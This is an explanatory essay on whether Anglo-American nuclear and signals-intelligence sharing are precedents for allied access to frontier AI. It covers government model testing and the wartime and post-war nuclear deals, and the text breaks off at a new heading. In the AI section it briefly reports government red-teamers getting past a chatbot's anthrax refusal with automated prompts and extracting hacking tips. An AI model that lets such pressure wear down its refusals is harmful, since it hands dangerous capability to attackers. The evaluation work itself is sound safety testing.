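# Allied nuclear and intelligence sharing as precedents for access to frontier AI

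## What counts as a shared strategic secret, and what does access to frontier AI mean?

A strategic secret is knowledge, material or equipment that gives a state an advantage over its rivals for as long as they lack it. States normally keep such secrets to themselves, but since the 1940s the United States has shared two kinds with a few close allies. It has shared the means of making nuclear weapons, chiefly with Britain. It also shares signals intelligence, which is what a state learns by intercepting communications and other electronic signals, with Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, its partners in the Five Eyes. Nuclear sharing began in 1943, stopped in 1946 and resumed in 1958. Signals intelligence sharing has continued almost without a break since the Second World War.

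Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, could now be shared under similar arrangements. American companies build the strongest models, allied governments want to examine and use them, and in 2026 the US government cut off allied access twice and restored it both times. Whether the older arrangements make good precedents depends on what the partners shared. The term "access" is as loose for an AI model as it was for a bomb project, where it could mean a report, a set of drawings or a shipment of uranium.

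### Bombs, intercepts and models

A nuclear weapon releases energy by splitting uranium or plutonium nuclei in a chain reaction, and the hard part is making enough of the right material. Natural uranium contains only about 0.72% uranium-235, the variety a uranium bomb needs, according to LibreTexts' *The Manhattan Project Labs and Fuel*. Almost all the rest is uranium-238. The two are chemically identical, so ordinary chemical processes can't separate them. Engineers instead enrich uranium by repeatedly exploiting the slight difference in mass until the proportion of uranium-235 is high enough. Reactors make plutonium by bombarding uranium-238 with neutrons, and chemists then extract the small amount that forms. Engineers designed the T Plant at Hanford, in Washington State, to extract about 250 grams of plutonium a day from a ton of irradiated uranium, according to the National Park Service's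 *Producing Plutonium*.

The Manhattan Project, the American wartime bomb programme, spent most of its money and labour on this production. The Nuclear Museum describes Oak Ridge, in Tennessee, and Hanford as industrial sites, while bomb design was done separately at Los Alamos in New Mexico. A country could therefore know a lot about how a bomb works and still be years away from having one.

Signals intelligence is produced from other people's messages in several stages. Operators collect the traffic. Analysts study who is signalling whom, when and how often, which can reveal a fleet's movements before anyone has read a message. Codebreakers attack the ciphers, and linguists translate what they recover. The UKUSA Agreement, which Britain and the United States signed on 5 March 1946, provides for exchange of the products of every stage. The *UKUSA Agreement Release* from the National Security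 Agency, the American signals intelligence service, traces the pact to separate wartime relationships that the US Army and Navy built with the British and the Dominions.

An AI model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights. Developers set the weights by running huge quantities of data through a network of calculations and adjusting the numbers until the network's outputs improve. Training is expensive. Ian Hogarth, the technology investor who now chairs Britain's AI testing body, spoke in a 2023 interview for TIME's *Ian Hogarth* of companies paying $100 million for a single training run. Like a decrypted message, and unlike plutonium, the finished weights can be copied for almost nothing, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model.

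Most leading American developers keep their models "closed", meaning the weights stay on machines the company controls and outsiders use the model through a chat product or a programming interface. Anyone can download the weights of an "open-weight" model.

### How a government tests a model it does not hold

Britain founded the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. AISI is a directorate of the science and technology department and calls itself the first state-backed organisation dedicated to making advanced AI safe, secure and beneficial. It had roughly 100 staff by May 2026, from intelligence agencies, universities and AI companies, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The newspaper put its government funding at £360 million. AISI's American counterpart, the Center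 for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), was due to receive about $10 million for 2026.

CAISI is smaller but closer to the companies' own government. It is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and is the industry's main contact in Washington for testing. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often give it versions with safeguards reduced or removed, and its agreements allow testing in classified settings. AISI assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, according to *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a study for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defence think tank.

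Both bodies depend on developers' consent. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, stress that AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model. The European Union's AI Office has that power under the AI Act. Testers don't need consent for open-weight models, because they can download them. For example, CAISI has evaluated several models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, according to NIST.

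A tester can learn a good deal without the weights. Under "black-box" access, the model runs on the developer's computers, and the tester sends it questions and studies the answers. "Grey-box" access adds a partial view of the internals, for example the scores from which the model picks each next word. "White-box" access lets the tester inspect the whole system and retrain it. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that a developer can offer some of the deeper tools through an interface without releasing the weights. They also distinguish access to the model from two other things an evaluator needs, which are time and information about the model (training data, safeguards, the company's own test results).

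Deeper access carries risks for the developer. An evaluator who sees enough of the next-word scores can infer the model's size and architecture, and one who can retrain the model learns how to defeat its safeguards. Hurel and her co-authors list model theft, tampering and stolen credentials among the dangers. Their matrix of access types and risks is useful because it shows that testing is not inherently harmless, but Google supported the project and they did not study testing by government regulators.

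The methods themselves are fairly concrete. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from October 2024, describes four:

- Automated question sets, which another AI model marks against experts' rubrics, give a quick first reading.
- Agent tests hand the model software tools and a goal, often to find a hidden "flag" somewhere in a target computer system.
- Specialists probe the model by hand, either through a fixed scenario or with an open-ended aim.
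- Human studies compare how well people do a task with the model and with existing tools such as internet search, which shows how much the model adds.

Some of this work is adversarial. New York Times reporters watched four AISI experts ask a chatbot how to make anthrax and, when it refused, overcome the refusal with thousands of automated prompts. The same team took about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT. AISI passes such results to the company, which tries to fix the weakness.

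Time is often the tightest limit on testing. AISI estimated in 2024 that its lightest round of tests took one to two weeks, including checking and writing up the results, and that its most thorough round took several weeks. Charnock and colleagues note that AISI had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. That was too short for even the lightest round with full checking and write-up, unless AISI had become much faster since 2024. A clean result also cannot certify a model as safe, because testers may have failed to draw out an ability that the model has. AISI said in 2024 that the science was too young for certification. Two years later it was still warning the Prime Minister that current safety methods have "significant limitations", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

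### Six levels of sharing

Testing is one of several things an ally might ask for. The table lists six, with an example of each from the three fields. Two of the AI examples, Mythos and Fable, are Anthropic models. Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026 but did not release it to the public because of its hacking ability. That June, it launched Fable, a model of the same class, for general use.

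| What the ally gets | Nuclear | Signals intelligence | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished findings | The MAUD report of 1941, in which British scientists judged a uranium bomb feasible and which London passed to Washington | The Zimmermann telegram, which Britain decoded and gave to Washington in 1917 | AISI's public report on two years of model testing |
| A right to test or inspect | International inspectors' checks on fissile material in other states' civil plants | Alan Turing's examination of an American speech scrambler for the British government in 1943 | AISI's tests of Mythos and Fable before release |
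| Technical know-how | Warhead design information, under the 1958 treaty | Codebreaking methods, under the UKUSA Agreement | AISI's testing software, which other countries' institutes use |
| The thing itself | American enriched uranium in return for British plutonium, after 1959 | Raw intercepts | Model weights, so far those of open-weight models |
| Staff inside the other side's programme | British scientists at Los Alamos | American codebreakers at Bletchley Park | Exchanges of experts between the British and American institutes |
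| A say over use | The 1943 promise that neither side would use the bomb without the other's consent | The third-party rule, under which a recipient needs the supplier's permission to pass material on | Informal influence over a developer's safeguards, with no veto |

An ally can have one of these without the others. A British minister told the House of Lords in June 2026 that AISI was among "only a handful of organisations" to have had both Mythos and Fable before release, according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the parliamentary record. But The New York Times reported that AISI's researchers do not learn how developers train their leading models. The know-how that is shared is about testing. AISI gives away its evaluation software, Inspect, and several other national institutes have adopted it. Signals intelligence partners went much further in sharing know-how early on.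 The NSA has released a set of rules from February 1946 for coordinating cryptanalysis, traffic analysis and "associated techniques".

The lower half of the AI column has little in it. An ally that insists on holding a model can download an open-weight one, but it will usually lag behind the best closed models. AISI found that two recent Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on hacking tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

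The AI Safety Institute's *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership* lists "expert talent transfers" alongside joint testing, shared research and shared model access, but these transfers are between two government testing bodies. They are a weaker parallel to Los Alamos than they seem, because the British scientists there worked inside the programme that built the weapon. The AI equivalent would be allied officials working in a developer's training team.

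Of the levels of access, a say over use is the one allied governments have least of. AISI cannot stop a release, whereas the United States can stop a great deal because it is the host state (the country whose law governs the firms). On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees. The order showed that allied users "can lose access to a frontier model overnight", as RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* puts it.

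### Knowing about a danger and having the capability

The six levels serve two purposes. An ally may want to know what a system can do so that it can prepare, or it may want to use or build the system itself. For example, a government planning air-raid shelters has to know how far a bomb's blast and radiation reach, but it can know that without seeing the bomb's design.

Britain's handling of Mythos in April 2026 is a clear case of the first want. AISI was the only government body outside the United States with access to the model for safety testing, and it published its findings six days after Anthropic's announcement. According to techUK's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* (2026), AISI judged Mythos substantially more capable in cyber offence than any model it had tested before. Ministers wrote to the country's businesses at once, which they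 could do without possessing Mythos. Kendall and Jarvis (2026), in *Open letter to businesses on AI cyber threats*, warned that AI models were becoming able to find software weaknesses and write the code to exploit them, work that used to require rare expertise.

Findings of this sort are also easy to share with other governments. Technology Secretary Liz Kendall said later that month that many other countries were "extremely interested" in learning from AISI's work (Reuters, *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*, 2026). In November Prime Minister Andy Burnham had AISI publish its briefing to him on the growing risks and offered its expertise to other governments (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026).

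A warning alone does not fix vulnerable software. A hospital or bank that wants to use an advanced model to find vulnerabilities in its own software needs to run the model repeatedly, for as long as attackers have something similar. RUSI therefore treats access for these defenders separately from access for governments and for independent evaluators. Being able to build advanced models is more demanding still. The minister who praised AISI's early access to Mythos and Fable also told the Lords that Britain was putting £1.6 billion into its own AI capabilities, so the government wants both early access and the ability to build.

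These two aims are hard to separate in practice. Testers want the version of a model without safeguards so they can measure how much harm it could do, and during the test they can use the dangerous capability, even if only through an interface. Their notes on how they defeated a safeguard would also help an attacker. A host state that is glad to share warnings may therefore hesitate to allow the testing that produces them.

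### From 1943 to 2026

- **August 1943:** Roosevelt and Churchill sign the Quebec Agreement to pool work on the atomic bomb.
- **March 1946:** Britain and the United States sign the UKUSA Agreement on signals intelligence.
- **August 1946:** The McMahon Act, the first American atomic energy law, bars the sharing of nuclear secrets with any foreign country.
- **July 1958:** The Mutual Defence Agreement reopens nuclear weapons exchange between the United States and Britain.
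- **April 2024:** The British and American AI safety institutes agree to test models jointly.
- **June 2026:** Washington suspends foreign access to Anthropic's newest models, and later lifts the suspension.
- **September 2026:** The White House asks OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from AISI, wanting American systems secure first, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026).
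- **October 2026:** The administration reverses that request, as reported in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), after 17 days by Cavanaugh and Camilleri's count.

Within five months in 1946, under the same president, the United States agreed to share intelligence with Britain and made it a crime to share nuclear secrets with it. Why did intelligence sharing survive while nuclear sharing took twelve years to recover, and which of the two does access to frontier AI resemble?

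## How did Britain and the United States agree to share the atomic bomb project in 1943?

Roosevelt and Churchill established the terms of the wartime nuclear partnership in the Quebec Agreement, which they signed in secret in August 1943. Two years earlier, when Britain was ahead of the United States in bomb research, Roosevelt had suggested running the work jointly, but Churchill did not pursue the offer. By the time he wanted a partnership, the Americans hardly needed British help, and Britain had to accept terms that they could interpret narrowly.

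### Britain's early lead

Physicists had assumed that an atomic bomb would need tons of uranium-235. In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists at the University of Birmingham, calculated that about a kilogram would be enough, as Lee (2022) recounts in *Crucial?*, a study of Britain's part in the bomb. Their figure was too low, but it made a bomb look feasible. In their six-page memorandum, they also warned that radioactive fallout would kill indiscriminately. They still urged Britain to start work, because the only answer they could see to a German bomb was "a counter-threat with a similar bomb". Brown, in *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation*, treats that passage as the first statement of nuclear deterrence.

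A government committee, code-named MAUD, took up the idea. In the summer of 1941 it reported that a bomb was feasible, though very expensive, and might be ready by the end of 1943. By September Churchill had approved a weapons programme, code-named Tube Alloys. He was the first national leader to approve one.

Britain had already begun sharing its uranium research with the Americans. Churchill had at first been unwilling to share scientific secrets without "something very definite in return", but the mission Sir Henry Tizard led to Washington in the autumn of 1940 set no conditions. One of its members, John Cockcroft, briefed American scientists on the uranium work. The MAUD reports got little American response until Mark Oliphant, the Birmingham professor who had first passed on the Frisch-Peierls memorandum, flew over in August 1941, officially to discuss radar. He made sure the American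 uranium committee knew the findings, then took them to the physicist Ernest Lawrence at Berkeley.

On 11 October 1941 Roosevelt wrote to Churchill proposing that the two countries' efforts be "coordinated or even jointly conducted". Churchill replied two months later, saying only that he was considering the matter. Lee considers this one of Churchill's more serious mistakes in dealing with the Americans.

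Britain was reluctant because Churchill's scientific adviser, Lord Cherwell, had warned him that whoever owned an enrichment plant could dictate terms to the rest of the world. However much he trusted a neighbour, Cherwell wrote, he was "very much averse to putting myself completely at his mercy". Britain was in much the position he feared after 1946. But by holding back, it had lost its best chance to bargain for a share in a plant, and it still had none of its own.

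### A dwindling asset

The American programme grew quickly after Pearl Harbor, and British scientists who visited early in 1942 found it ahead of theirs. Sir John Anderson, the minister in charge of Tube Alloys, warned Churchill that wartime Britain could not build the plants a bomb required. According to Brown, Britain could not spare the steel or skilled workers for even a pilot plant. Anderson called the British research "a dwindling asset" and wrote that "unless we capitalise it quickly" the Americans would outstrip it.

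Britain had knowledge to trade, which lost its value much faster than a working plant would have. American laboratories were running their own experiments with far more money and people, and Britain could no longer offer them results they had already reached themselves.

In June 1942 Churchill asked Roosevelt to pool everything on equal terms. Lee writes that Roosevelt was no longer interested, but the International Churchill Society (2013) says the two men agreed to unrestricted sharing. Either way, they put nothing in writing, so the Americans running the project could either not know of any promise or pretend not to.

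By December 1942 the United States was moving from research to building factories, and James Conant, one of Roosevelt's chief science advisers, wanted to leave the British out of most of what came next. *Conant on the Role of the British in the Manhattan Project* (Wellerstein, 2012) sets out his argument that allies share military secrets to help win the war they are fighting. Britain was not going to produce uranium-235 or plutonium during the war, so Conant reasoned that telling it how would not help. He also thought the project would be easier to keep secret if fewer people knew about it.

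The committee that ran the American project adopted this argument. Its chairman was Vannevar Bush, the head of American wartime science. The National Security Archive's *Report on Present Status and Future Program on Atomic Fission Bombs* (1942) preserves the three options that the committee put to the government: stop all exchange, share everything, or share only what the recipient could use at once. It recommended the last, which would have worked as follows:

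- On gaseous diffusion, a method of enriching uranium, the American firms and the British team working on the same process would exchange freely.
- On electromagnetic separation, a rival method, there would be no exchange, because the British were not working on it.
- On plutonium and heavy water, which some reactors need, the two sides would exchange scientific research but no plant designs.
- On bomb design, at the new laboratory in New Mexico, the British would get nothing.

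The committee knew that the British might resent this. If exchange stopped altogether, the project might lose the help of Hans von Halban, a heavy-water specialist whom the British were moving to Canada, and the Canadian government might withhold heavy water and uranium ore. The committee expected delay but no serious damage. Its reasoning is hard to fault if the current war was the only reason to share, but the British did not accept that it was. They also wanted to know how to make a bomb after the war, and Wellerstein notes that Bush and Conant suspected them of looking ahead to post-war prestige and commerce.

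Roosevelt approved the restriction that month, even though it would do some harm to the American project, according to the encyclopedia entry *Quebec Agreement*. In a February 1943 telegram, *Prime Minister Churchill to the President’s Special Assistant (Hopkins)*, Churchill complained to Harry Hopkins, the president's closest aide, that the War Department wanted news of British experiments "while refusing altogether any information about theirs". He got no quick answer. The State Department's *List of papers* shows that he wrote again on 27 February and 20 March, and that his foreign secretary, Anthony Eden, asked about a reply in April. Bush finally discussed the problem with Cherwell and Hopkins on 25 May. Roosevelt apparently did not learn what they had said until 24 June, according to the editors' note to Bush's *Hopkins–Bush–Cherwell meeting, 3:30 p.m* (1943).

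### The five clauses of the Quebec Agreement

Churchill did better with Roosevelt in person. In Lee's account, the president restored collaboration in return for Churchill's agreement that an American would command the Normandy landings. Anderson and Bush had worked out the rules for exchanging information, starting from a memorandum by Churchill. That memorandum also covered politics and the post-war period. Bush recalled in Atomic Archive's *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* that he had told Roosevelt he was giving no advice on those points. The president's scientific advisers therefore did least to shape the most far-reaching clauses.

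Roosevelt and Churchill signed the Quebec Agreement on 19 August 1943. The text, in Atomic Archive's *Quebec Agreement* (1943), is barely two pages long and consists of a preamble and five clauses. According to the preamble, pooling British and American brains and resources would finish the project sooner, and duplicating large plants on both sides of the Atlantic would waste resources.

1. Neither country would ever use the bomb against the other.
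2. Neither would use it against anyone else without the other's consent. On paper, Britain now had a veto over a weapon that it could not build.
3. Neither would give information about the project to third parties except by mutual consent.
4. The president would set the terms on which Britain could benefit from the industrial and commercial side of atomic energy after the war. Churchill disclaimed any interest beyond what the president considered "fair and just". The preamble and this clause both refer to the heavy American share of the cost.
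5. A Combined Policy Committee in Washington would oversee the work, under rules on who could learn what.

The committee had three American members (Bush, Conant and Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War), two British members and one Canadian, the minister C. D. Howe. Its job was to agree the programme of work in the two countries, keep it under review, allocate scarce materials and plant, and settle disputes over what the agreement meant.

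The committee's members and their immediate technical advisers could exchange information on everything. Scientists were to have "full and effective interchange" only with people working in the same part of the field. The two countries could share information about the design, construction and operation of large plants only through "ad hoc arrangements" that the committee approved and that would help finish the project "at the earliest moment".

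That last test was close to the American position of December 1942. Britain was building no large plants, so its engineers could seldom show that seeing the American ones would help finish the bomb sooner. On bomb design, however, the agreement gave Britain much more than the earlier plan, which would have excluded it from the New Mexico laboratory.

The agreement has no end date, and apart from the commercial clause it contains nothing about exchange after the war. It was an executive agreement, which Roosevelt made without asking the Senate to approve a treaty. Neither country's public knew of it. UK Parliament's *Articles of agreement governing collaboration* (1943) lists a command paper for it from 1954.

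### Inside Los Alamos, outside Hanford

Peierls, Oliphant, the physicist Francis Simon and James Chadwick, the discoverer of the neutron, reached Washington almost as soon as the leaders had signed, but found nothing to do. An American memorandum of the time, reprinted in *America at war! (1941--)*, complains that Wallace Akers, the director of Tube Alloys, had brought over four eminent scientists without consulting anyone, and that the Americans could not use them until the new committee had set rules. It also blames Akers's background in the chemical industry for trouble in earlier talks.

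General Leslie Groves, the army engineer who ran the Manhattan Project, had never wanted the British in it. His biographer, Robert Norris, argues in a comment on Wellerstein's article that the clause on ad hoc arrangements gave Groves the wording he needed to withhold information about the plants. One of his first steps was to show the British a progress report he had written for Roosevelt, and they were staggered by how much the Americans had already done.

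Britain sent no more than about 30 scientists to Los Alamos, according to Lee, and nearly a third of the mission's long-term members led research groups. Wellerstein writes that Groves kept the British almost entirely out of Hanford, where the Americans produced plutonium, apart from one visit by Chadwick, although they learned a lot about plutonium at Los Alamos. Britain therefore came out of the war knowing much more about designing a bomb than about making the material for one. Lee adds that even the design knowledge was fragmentary, because the project kept its sections apart.

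Letting the British in compromised the project's secrecy, as Conant had feared. Klaus Fuchs, a member of the British mission, passed bomb designs to the Soviet Union, and Wellerstein calls him the most significant of the wartime atomic spies.

Canada had a seat on the Combined Policy Committee although it had not signed the agreement. It supplied uranium ore, and a US-funded plant at Trail, British Columbia, was to make half a ton of heavy water a month. It also set up laboratories at Montreal and Chalk River. In return it learned little, because Groves more or less excluded the Canadians from American information. In an April 1946 letter in the State Department's files, the Canadian embassy pointed out the imbalance, reminding Washington that Canada had given it full information on all Canadian atomic work during the war and since.

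### How much did the British contribute?

The official American history of the Manhattan Project called the British contribution "in no sense vital" and its technical and engineering side "practically nil". In August 1945 Groves thanked the British mission for its "great contributions", but in his 1963 memoir he recalled no direct British contribution to the project's success and described the British as merely "helpful". Some British writers, by contrast, have claimed that their country's scientists invented the bomb.

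Lee rejects both versions. She concludes that the United States would have built a bomb before Germany even without the British, but doubts that it would have been ready by August 1945. She also concludes that the British mission mattered far more than its size suggests. William Penney, for example, brought expertise in blast waves and was the only Briton on the committee that drew up the list of Japanese targets. An experiment by Frisch helped determine how much enriched uranium the Hiroshima type of bomb needed, which Lee thinks made a full test of it unnecessary. Wellerstein, who has little sympathy for Conant's claim that the British had nothing to offer, credits them with "major contributions" at Los Alamos.

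Some of this disagreement is about which years to count. The dismissive American verdict is easiest to defend for the production plants, but Groves had kept the British away from most of that work, so their record there is weak evidence of what they could have done. Britain's best claim to have contributed dates from 1940 and 1941, when the Frisch-Peierls memorandum, the MAUD reports and Oliphant's lobbying helped push the Americans into a serious effort. Britain handed over that knowledge before securing anything in exchange.

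### Uranium and the French scientists

Britain had more bargaining power over uranium ore. The American report of December 1942 had called control of atomic energy through ore doubtful, because deposits are small and widely scattered. Roosevelt and Churchill nevertheless tried this in June 1944 by setting up the Combined Development Trust to buy uranium and thorium abroad for both countries, above all from the Belgian Congo.

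The Combined Policy Committee decided how to divide the ore. This mattered more after the war because a British reactor would need uranium that the Americans also wanted for their plants. According to the October 1945 minutes that Groves and Makins signed, an American official already expected the British to ask for a different allocation if they decided to build a reactor. By early 1947, Brown writes, Britain was taking half the uranium shipped from the Congo while the American programme was critically short. Unlike the research of 1941, the ore kept its value as the Americans learned more.

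The rule on third parties caused trouble over France. Halban had worked in Paris with the physicist Frédéric Joliot, and their group had assigned its atomic patents to the French state research centre. When France fell in June 1940, Halban escaped to England with France's entire stock of heavy water and verbal instructions from Joliot to get the best possible terms for French interests. Britain employed him and three colleagues and later sent them to the Montreal laboratory. This account comes from Groves's memoir, excerpted in Isegoria's *France acquired a bargaining power out of all proportion*.

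Britain thus already had French partners with claims of their own when it promised the United States not to share information with anyone else. Late in 1944 Halban went to liberated Paris, with British permission, and met Joliot. Groves was furious and regarded the visit as a breach of the Quebec Agreement. His complaint that France had gained bargaining power "out of all proportion" to its patents was partisan, but the Americans did take on a partner without knowing all its obligations, and the French scientists could not be made to forget what they had learned.

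### British consent to the use of the bomb

The two governments applied the second clause only once. In April 1945 Field Marshal Sir Henry Maitland Wilson, Britain's representative in Washington, reported that the Americans planned to test a bomb in July and drop one on Japan in August. Officials agreed the next month to record British consent at a meeting of the Combined Policy Committee. Anderson asked Churchill for authority on 29 June, and Churchill initialled the request on 1 July. The Cabinet never discussed it, according to *The Nuclear Certificate*, a British Academy study of nuclear decisions. Clement Attlee, deputy prime minister until May and prime minister when the bombs fell, later wrote that he had not known the project was close to success.

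At the Pentagon on 4 July 1945, Wilson gave the British government's agreement to the United States using the atomic bomb against Japan. Bundy and Makins (1945) recorded both governments' agreement in *Minutes of a Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee*.

The Americans kept their promise to ask for British consent, but they asked when their plans were well advanced. Churchill had no wish to refuse, so nobody found out whether a refusal would have stopped them. The promise also depended on a handful of people remembering it, because both leaders had kept the agreement from most of their colleagues.

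### The Hyde Park aide-mémoire

Churchill had meanwhile obtained a broader promise from Roosevelt when they met in September 1944 at the president's home in Hyde Park, New York. They initialled a short note of their conversation, known as the Hyde Park aide-mémoire, which provided that "full collaboration" on atomic energy, for both military and commercial purposes, would continue after Japan's defeat "unless and until terminated by joint agreement". This filled the largest gap in the Quebec Agreement, which had not committed the two countries to collaborate after the war.

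In the rest of the note, which Atomic Archive's *The Roosevelt-Churchill “Tube Alloys” Deal* (1944) gives in full, the leaders rejected the idea of telling the world about the project as a step toward international control, and agreed that they might "perhaps, after mature consideration" use the bomb against Japan. They also ordered inquiries into Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist who had been urging openness, to make sure he leaked nothing to the Russians.

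Roosevelt did not consult his atomic advisers. A few days later he called in Bush and discussed post-war relations with Britain with Cherwell present. Bush wrote in the *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* that he was appalled, because the president seemed to have only partly thought the matter through. Bush and Conant had just sent Stimson a paper that discussed the need for a treaty with Britain, but Bush did not mention the treaty in front of Cherwell, as he explained in *Bush's Memo of Conference*. A treaty might have failed in the Senate, but if it had passed, it would have bound Roosevelt's successor far more firmly than an agreement that carried only two sets of initials.

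Roosevelt died in April 1945, and his officials could not find an authentic text of the note. Someone had misfiled the American copy at Hyde Park under "Tube Alloys", according to Military Wiki's *Quebec Agreement*, which cites the memoir of Groves's deputy, Kenneth Nichols. Stimson asked the British for a copy before the Potsdam conference of July 1945, so the entry is wrong to say that he learned of the note only after the war. Churchill sent him a photograph of it, which survives with the covering letter, *Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)*. Groves continued to doubt that the note was genuine until the American copy turned up. Under the note's terms, the promise could end only by joint agreement, but in August 1946 Congress passed the McMahon Act, which made no exception for Britain.

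## Why did the United States stop sharing in 1946?

The American government had largely stopped sharing nuclear information with Britain before the McMahon Act became law in August 1946. When the war ended, American officials told the British that sharing must stop until the two governments had made new arrangements. The two governments negotiated for months but failed to agree. Congress, which did not know about the wartime agreement they were trying to replace, turned the halt into a legal ban by passing the Act.

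### Two documents in two days

Clement Attlee went to Washington in November 1945 to keep the wartime partnership going. Arneson later explained to State Department colleagues, in *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, that circumstances had changed since Japan's surrender. Britain was starting its own atomic programme, which needed ore and industrial know-how. Governments wanted international control of atomic energy, and Congress was considering a domestic law. Truman had already announced on 8 October that the United States did not intend to give other countries the technical methods of making bombs, according to Wilson Center's *TASS Digest Mexican Press about Byrnes Statement etc*, a set of Soviet news agency reports.

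On successive days, Truman, Attlee and the Canadian prime minister, Mackenzie King, produced two documents that were hard to reconcile. Truman read out the first, a public declaration, on 15 November, with Attlee, King and congressional leaders present (Truman Library, 1945). The three leaders proposed a United Nations commission to control atomic energy. They would not share specialised information about its practical uses until nations had devised effective, reciprocal and enforceable safeguards, according to a news report of the time in Papers Past, New Zealand's newspaper archive.

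The next day they signed a short secret memorandum. In it they said they wanted "full and effective cooperation in the field of atomic energy" among their three countries, agreed to keep the Combined Policy Committee, and asked it to recommend arrangements.

General Groves and Sir John Anderson also signed a longer paper to guide the committee. In it, they limited "full and effective cooperation" to basic scientific research. The leaders had promised cooperation across the whole field, of which basic research mattered least to a country planning to build reactors. Brown writes that Groves, Vannevar Bush and James Byrnes, the Secretary of State, opposed the terms reached in Washington.

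### The objection under Article 102

In December, the Combined Policy Committee began work on a replacement for the Quebec Agreement. Robert Patterson, the Secretary of War, said Attlee's visit had been too short to draft a formal agreement. According to the committee's minutes, the new document would replace all of the old one, including its commercial clause. The committee told Groves, the British diplomat Roger Makins and a Canadian to write it as another executive agreement.

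Under their generous draft, each government would get the information its own atomic programme required, and the British had made clear that theirs would include large plants. The Office of the Historian's *Foreign policy aspects of United States development of atomic energy*, a list of the published papers, shows that the full committee had a draft report when it met on 15 February 1946.

While the committee was considering the draft, its American members raised a legal problem. Article 102 of the UN Charter, which came into force in October 1945, requires member states to register every new international agreement with the UN Secretariat, which then publishes it. The Quebec Agreement could stay secret because Roosevelt and Churchill had signed it two years before the Charter took effect. If they replaced it, the three governments would have had to publish an exclusive atomic pact just as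 they were asking the United Nations to take charge of atomic energy.

Britain had meanwhile announced that it would build large reactors to make plutonium. Arneson recalled that this raised "very sharply" a second American doubt about whether to help put such plants in a country so exposed to attack.

In April the British suggested a way round Article 102: the committee would record in its minutes how the three countries would cooperate until the UN talks were over, without signing anything new. At the meeting on 15 April the Americans, with Canadian support, replied that this too would change the basis of cooperation and that they would have to report it. The British answered that the leaders' November memorandum was then a dead letter, since cooperation was neither full nor effective. The Americans insisted that nothing should endanger the UN talks. The committee could not agree and referred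 the matter back to the three governments.

Article 102 posed a real difficulty, but the Americans applied it selectively. The leaders had kept the November memorandum secret even though it was newer than the Charter, and American and British officials secretly signed the UKUSA Agreement on signals intelligence in March 1946. A leak of that pact would have been less embarrassing, however, because the United Nations was not negotiating about codebreaking. The stronger evidence against Article 102 as the real reason is that it did not prevent the two countries from continuing under the Quebec Agreement, which nobody had to register. Attlee complained that Washington would not do that either.

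### Attlee and Truman exchange telegrams

Attlee cabled Truman the day after the meeting broke down. *Control of Atomic Weapons*, a newspaper instalment of Truman's memoirs, quotes and summarises the exchange at length. Attlee argued that full and effective cooperation had to mean a full exchange of information and a fair division of materials. The two countries had agreed to build the big plants in America, so the engineering knowledge had accumulated there, and Attlee argued that cooperation could hardly be full without it.

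Truman answered on 20 April that the Quebec Agreement had not obliged the United States to help Britain build plants after the war, and that the November phrase was "very general". He said nobody had told him the phrase was supposed to commit the Americans to engineering help with another plant. "Had that been done," he wrote, "I would not have signed the memorandum." He also did not want people to say that the three leaders had called for international control one day and arranged for a new British plant the next.

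According to Arneson, Truman maintained that the phrase covered only basic scientific information. The paper that Groves and Anderson signed supports this reading, but the committee's February draft, which Arneson describes as American, does not. Truman may well have been truthful about what he understood in November, when his visitors had little time to settle anything. By February, however, his officials had been willing to put a much wider meaning in writing.

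Attlee urged Mackenzie King, the Canadian prime minister, to take a strong line on what the memorandum meant, but King declined, according to Acheson (1946), *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of State (Acheson) to President Truman*. The Canadian embassy sent a letter about how much Canada had shared, adding that an American official worked permanently at Chalk River. Dean Acheson saw the letter as a way of avoiding the question.

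Attlee did not like the idea of waiting for the United Nations. He told Commonwealth leaders that spring that he was inclined to doubt whether international inspectors could control atomic energy, according to the *Minutes of Meeting of Prime Ministers* from Australia's foreign ministry (DFAT).

His second cable, on 7 June, was long and angry. He wrote that Britain had agreed to support the American project "in the confident belief" that it would freely receive what the Americans learned, and had put its own effort into radar and jet engines. He saw no conflict between the public declaration and continuing wartime cooperation until a wider system replaced it. He asked why the two countries should "abandon all further pooling of information" when they were still working together on uranium ore, where the United States gained most.

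Truman did not reply immediately. He explained in his memoirs that he could not state a policy to Britain until Congress had acted, and that any bill it passed would clearly restrict cooperation. The Senate had passed McMahon's bill on 1 June. Attlee's message mentions a bill's passage through the Senate, according to the archive summary in Nonproarchive's *Pages 15-20 from Truman. Papers of Harry S Truman. President's Secretary's Files* (2023), so he seems to have known of the vote when he wrote.

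The two governments did continue to cooperate on ore. In July 1946, while the House was voting on the bill, they agreed to split new supplies equally.

### How the McMahon bill changed

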